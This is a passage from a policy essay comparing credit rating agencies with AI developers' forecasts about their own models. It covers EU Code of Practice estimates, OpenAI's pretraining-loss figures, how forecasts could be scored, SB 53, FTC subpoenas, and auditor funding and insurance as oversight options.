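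Progress has been uneven. Hackers breached the NAIC's system for grading investments in June 2026. Some of it was still offline in late August, when Recamara (2026) reported in *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach* that insurers had more time to file private ratings. In September, the NAIC defended its supervision of private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). That month, Rodriguez (2026) reported on new checks of ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*.

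Egan-Jones has attracted the most attention from Washington. In 2013, after the SEC accused it of exaggerating its experience in its application, it agreed not to rate asset-backed or government securities as a registered agency for at least 18 months. In 2022 it paid a $1.7 million penalty over conflicts of interest. In July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote a letter asking about reports that some 20 Egan-Jones analysts had rated more than 3,000 private credit investments, or about 150 each.

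The SEC issued an order concerning Egan-Jones on August 12, 2026. The next day, Egan-Jones (2026) outlined its "path to registration" in response, which suggests that the SEC had denied it a registration it wanted. The NAIC accepts ratings only from agencies registered with the SEC. If an agency lost its registration, insurers could no longer use its ratings to set their capital, even if those ratings had been accurate.

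## AI developers' forecasts of their own models

Private ratings are hard to check because few people see them. The same is true of many forecasts that AI developers make about their own models. A capability forecast is a developer's prediction of what a model will be able to do, made before the developer trains or tests it. Developers give these forecasts to regulators, investors, outside evaluators and the public, and rarely have to report later whether they were right.

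### Estimates for the EU's AI Office

The European Union has come closest to making developers forecast. Its 2024 AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with those duties, according to the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed.

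Under the code, a signatory defines tiers of risk, such as levels of hacking skill. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, receives the full estimate, while the public sees at most a summary.

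An AI developer's estimate of when its models will reach a capability tier is easier to test than a rating agency's letter grade, because it concerns a dated event and can include probabilities. But each developer defines its own tiers, so it also decides what counts as reaching one.

The European Commission wants these estimates to be more rigorous. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission has discussed requiring structured forecasting methods and combining forecasts from across the industry. A combined forecast would help the AI Office spot a developer whose risk estimates were unusually low, but not a bias that all developers shared.

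The AI Office's full enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying misleading information. A developer does not break the rules merely because an honest estimate turns out to be wrong.

### Statements in safety frameworks

Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, which lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the company's planned response to each. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require developers to forecast dates or probabilities in the frameworks or the summaries.

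Every safety framework implies a forecast that the planned safeguards will be enough. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about their safeguards, so auditors have little to verify. Rating agencies create the same problem when they define their grades only in words.

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety report on a research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold in the near future. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having crossed it, but said that it had no definitive evidence and was acting as a precaution. The forecast seems to have come true within five months, but it was fulfilled by OpenAI's own decision about how to treat the product.

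Developers also share forecasts privately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's private statements about its expectations and plans when it assessed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Brundage and colleagues. If those expectations were too low, METR's assessment would have understated the risks, and readers could not have traced the error to OpenAI's statements.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

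In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (2022). Developers usually keep these figures secret. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over all tokens in the test.

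| Model or forecast | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new pace, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months. This seemingly small improvement would take about three years at the old pace.

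Pachocki therefore published a measurement of the past along with some forecasts, which are hard to score. He gave no date for reaching the range of 0.68 to 0.70 and did not define a transformative capability. He also wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, a claim that would remain true even if none came.

Pachocki wants developers to use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable,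 be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from later training.

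In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models would still improve under a limit on loss. He compared the losses of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on an index of many capability tests. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A binding limit might slow progress less than that, because developers would put more effort into the later stages of development.

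The measure would also be fairly easy to game. Ivanov notes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. A developer near a limit would have a reason to look for subtler versions of this trick. Outsiders would struggle to catch it if the developer ran the test on its own data, as OpenAI did with its own code.

### Which forecasts have outcomes to check

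Developers have had their clearest success in predicting loss. OpenAI described one such forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023:

1. It trained smaller models by the same method, using far less computing power.
2. It fitted a curve to their losses.
3. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code.

The prediction was accurate. OpenAI also recorded in advance how often it expected GPT-4 to solve programming problems of different difficulty. Most of those forecasts were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The forecasts were numerical and had a clear test, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish and scored them itself.

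Forecasts of more important abilities have less of a track record. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The estimates under the EU code are recent and not fully public, so only the AI Office could compare them with what happened.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That period has now begun. AI has proved several famous conjectures in mathematics since the forecast, but a sceptic could say that mathematics is only one discipline, and Anthropic named no test that would settle the disagreement.

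### What regulators and investors want to hear

A rating agency's clients nearly always want a higher rating, but the audiences for an AI developer's forecasts want different things. The developer has an incentive to understate danger to regulators, because it may have to add safeguards, pay for more tests or delay a product if it says dangerous abilities are near. It also has an incentive to overstate capability to investors, because it may raise less money if it says valuable abilities are far away.

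These incentives often concern the same event. A model that can find flaws in software by itself is valuable to a security company and dangerous in the hands of criminals. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that it expects such a model in 2029 and tells investors to expect it in 2027. The company does not believe at least one of these forecasts, and anyone who saw both could tell before 2027. Comparing them would be one of the easiest checks a regulator could make, but the public cannot do the same while the forecast given to the regulator is secret.

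A careful company can avoid the contradiction by forecasting both strong models and strong safeguards. It can then tell investors about the models and regulators about the safeguards. In that case the forecast about safeguards most needs checking, and Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims were also vaguest there.

Fear of rivals might also keep a developer silent about its progress, even if it had no wish to mislead a regulator. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Developers even have some incentives to exaggerate danger, because warning that a model is frighteningly capable also advertises the model.

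### Developers compared with rating agencies

| | Rating agencies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the forecast | A client's debt | Their own product |
| Forecasts to score | Thousands of debts | A few major models a year |
| Event | Default, which the SEC has defined for published statistics | No agreed event |
| Other forecasts of the same thing | Often from two or three agencies | Few, because outsiders lack the data |
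| Control over the outcome | Little | Considerable |
| Public record | Default tables and rating histories | No common form |

The first difference makes the conflict of interest worse. An agency with thousands of clients can offend one without losing much revenue, but a developer that declares its main model too dangerous to sell may give up most of its revenue. But a developer also knows far more about its model than an agency knows about a borrower, and it may have to pay for some of the harm if its forecast is wrong.

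AI developers can influence whether their own forecasts come true, in a way that has no close parallel in credit ratings. A developer can postpone a training run or decide that a borderline model has not reached a threshold. If it predicts that a model could help terrorists and then restricts the model, the prediction may look mistaken when no attack occurs, even if it was correct. To score such forecasts fairly, evaluators would have to test what the model could do without safeguards instead of waiting for someone to misuse it.

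Developers have so few models to forecast that even a perfect record is limited evidence of accuracy. If a developer makes 12 forecasts without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%, by the formula used for groups of borrowers without a default. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% at the same confidence level would take 59 forecasts without a miss, or nearly 15 years at four forecasts a year.

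The forecasts are also unlikely to be independent. Twelve forecasts by one team about successive versions of one model could all be right for the same reason and later fail together, as the mortgage ratings did.

Developers could build a track record faster by forecasting many test results for each model, as OpenAI did with programming problems. But that record would mostly show how well they predict routine abilities, where errors do little harm. A developer could predict hundreds of test scores correctly and still fail to foresee an ability that matters far more.

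### What a public record would need

A forecast that outsiders could score might read: "There is a 30% chance that by June 30, 2027, one of our models, tested without safeguards, will complete at least half of the tasks in this hacking test." It would need four things:

- **A probability.** Words such as "could" and "conceivably" fit any outcome. Among 20 forecasts of 30%, about six should come true, although anything from two to ten would be unremarkable.
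- **A date.** Without one, a forecast that has not come true is merely early.
- **A resolution rule.** The developer would name the test, the pass mark, the tools the model may use and the person who decides. It could not change these after seeing the results.
- **Every withdrawn forecast.** Otherwise a developer could delete its likely mistakes before they came due.

Keeping withdrawn forecasts in the record matters as much for AI developers as it does for rating agencies. Suppose a developer gives ten events a 90% chance each, and only six happen. If, shortly before the deadline, it withdraws three of the four forecasts that are about to fail, its record shows six successes out of seven, or 86%. That looks well calibrated, but the success rate across all ten forecasts is 60%.

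The record would also have to be made at the time of the forecast. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies make records as events happen. A forecast that a company reconstructs from memory after a launch will tend to resemble what happened.

Even complete records would be misleading if developers chose all the questions. They could forecast what they were sure of and leave out the abilities that might surprise them. The SEC's tables prevent this by covering everyone an agency rated on a given date, and a regulator could do something similar by giving every developer the same list of questions each year.

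A forecast can reveal a company's plans, so a developer may reasonably want to keep it secret. The developer could deposit its forecasts with a regulator immediately and publish them after the forecast dates pass. Rating agencies also publish their rating histories with a delay, and those ratings can still be scored.

### Would harsher penalties help?

If the law punished developers only for dangers they failed to predict, they would have the same reason to give needless warnings as a rating agency that faces lawsuits only over high ratings. How often they did so would depend on how a warning affected their business. Saying in a report that a model "may pose serious risks" does a developer almost no harm and may attract customers, so developers would probably say it in every report, and readers would learn to ignore it. Placing a model in a higher risk tier is a greater burden if the company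 must then add safeguards or delay the launch. Regulators should therefore give more weight to warnings that place such a burden on the developer.

Developers might also stop forecasting. Rating agencies avoided liability in 2010 by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings, and a developer could similarly decline to sign the EU code. It would avoid less than the agencies did, because the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that do not sign. A developer could instead satisfy the code with a very wide estimate, such as "between 2027 and 2035", which would be almost impossible to get wrong.

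A better rule would punish developers for failing to forecast, for hiding forecasts and for lying, but not for honest error. Regulators could publish each company's score and let customers, insurers and investors draw their own conclusions. Companies would still have an incentive to be accurate, and they would have less reason to be vague because they wouldn't be fined for being wrong.

### False statements under SB 53 and the FTC's inquiry

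California's SB 53 already penalizes some dishonest forecasts by AI developers. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

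The exemption covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so the rule seems to reach further than the insincerity that governments alleged against S&P. Suppose a developer announces that its next model will be unable to help with cyberattacks, and the model turns out to be very good at it. If the company had tested earlier models carefully and believed the forecast, the exemption should protect it. If its researchers had privately predicted the opposite, the statement was not in good faith. If nobody had run any tests, the company might have been sincere but still unreasonable.

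The penalty is small, however, at no more than $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. By comparison, S&P paid $15 million in the case over its misleading article about the Great Depression. The rule also encourages vagueness, since a company that makes no specific claim about risk has little to defend. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

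The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is relying on an older law against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to both companies in an inquiry begun that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, though an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

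The FTC has to prove only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. This standard suits claims about the present, such as whether a safeguard exists, better than it suits forecasts, because a prediction can fail without having misled anyone when the company made it. The FTC's documents could still matter for forecasts if they showed that a company's staff expected a danger its public statements denied.

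### Who pays AI auditors

Courts and regulators usually act after a misleading statement. Auditors could check a developer's claims beforehand but, like the rating agencies, they face the problem of who should pay them. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Current evaluations fall well short of this standard. Evaluators usually get a few weeks at most and sometimes only days. Developers take part voluntarily and can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model.

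Most of the money for AI audits comes from philanthropy and the developers. In an appendix on "auditee pays" funding, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may approve their work without proper scrutiny. They list several other sources of funding, including insurers, customers in high-risk industries, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. There is little evidence about which works best, so they do not recommend one, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

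Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment supports the idea behind the Franken amendment, that the subject of an assessment should not choose the assessor, but it changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment mattered.

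Advocates of auditing have interests too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, now runs a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the institute's funders include Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance. The institute has also accepted donations from current and former employees of AI developers, but not from executives.

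### Verification bodies in Connecticut and Congress

Fathom favors a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies, which compete to check whether developers meet those goals. Supporters say specialists can keep up with the technology better than a government agency can, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

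| Measure | Status | Role of verification bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted in spring 2026 | The state may approve up to five for a pilot, and their certificates would help companies in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The largest developers would have to hire one, which would report to federal overseers |
| California's SB 813 | Failed in 2026 | Certificates would have shielded developers from injury claims |

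Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for reporting incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The act would also require outside reviews, a requirement OpenAI supports (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

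The Institute for Law and AI objects that under all three measures developers would typically choose and pay the body that certifies them. This is the issuer-pays model, and it would let a developer shop for the most lenient licensed body. A legal shield would make the problem worse by making a certificate valuable to the developer even if nobody believed it, as capital rules did for credit ratings.

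Supporters reply that the alternative is worse. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom argues that transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois still leave developers "grading their own homework". A supporter of the FRONTIER Act wrote in Fortune in August 2026 that aircraft makers and drug companies do not get the final say on their own products. This comparison is a good argument for outside checks, but it does not show that the developer should choose the checker.

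Fathom's more detailed answer is to separate the company that builds a model from those who test it and set the standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes OpenAI's proposal because developers would hire their own auditors without the same protections against conflicts of interest. It views Anthropic's proposal more favourably because it includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones for catastrophic risks.

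In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business", and that accreditors should therefore supervise evaluators. Accreditation would help if the accreditor could compare evaluators' conclusions with what the models later did. SEC staff supervise rating agencies without judging whether their ratings are good, and an AI accreditor with the same limits could approve a lenient evaluator every year.

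### Insurance as an alternative

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Unlike a rating agency, which doesn't have to buy the bonds it rates, an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger, so it would have a reason to investigate before selling a policy.

The price of insurance would also imply a numerical forecast. If an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover and needs half of that for its costs and profit, it has $10 million left for claims in an average year. That implies a chance of at most 1% a year that it will have to pay the full amount. BBB ratings and safety frameworks don't give outsiders such a precise forecast.

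Insurers can also make their customers safer. An employee of an AI insurance company argues on the Institute for Law and AI's blog that insurers benefit directly when policyholders reduce risk, and cites car insurers that train drivers and monitor their driving.

The main objection is that insurers do not yet know enough to set a sensible price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers often cannot see which models a customer uses or whether the customer's safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify customers' security. CSIS recommends licensed verification bodies to supply the missing information. Insurance would then depend on verification instead of replacing it, although the insurer could choose and pay the verifier.

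Insurers can also forecast badly, even when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage-backed CDOs. It misjudged the risk and needed a government rescue when the CDOs collapsed.

Insurance would also be weakest against the largest disasters. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of harm or $100 billion. It would have good reason to worry about how likely an accident was, but much less reason to care how bad it could get.
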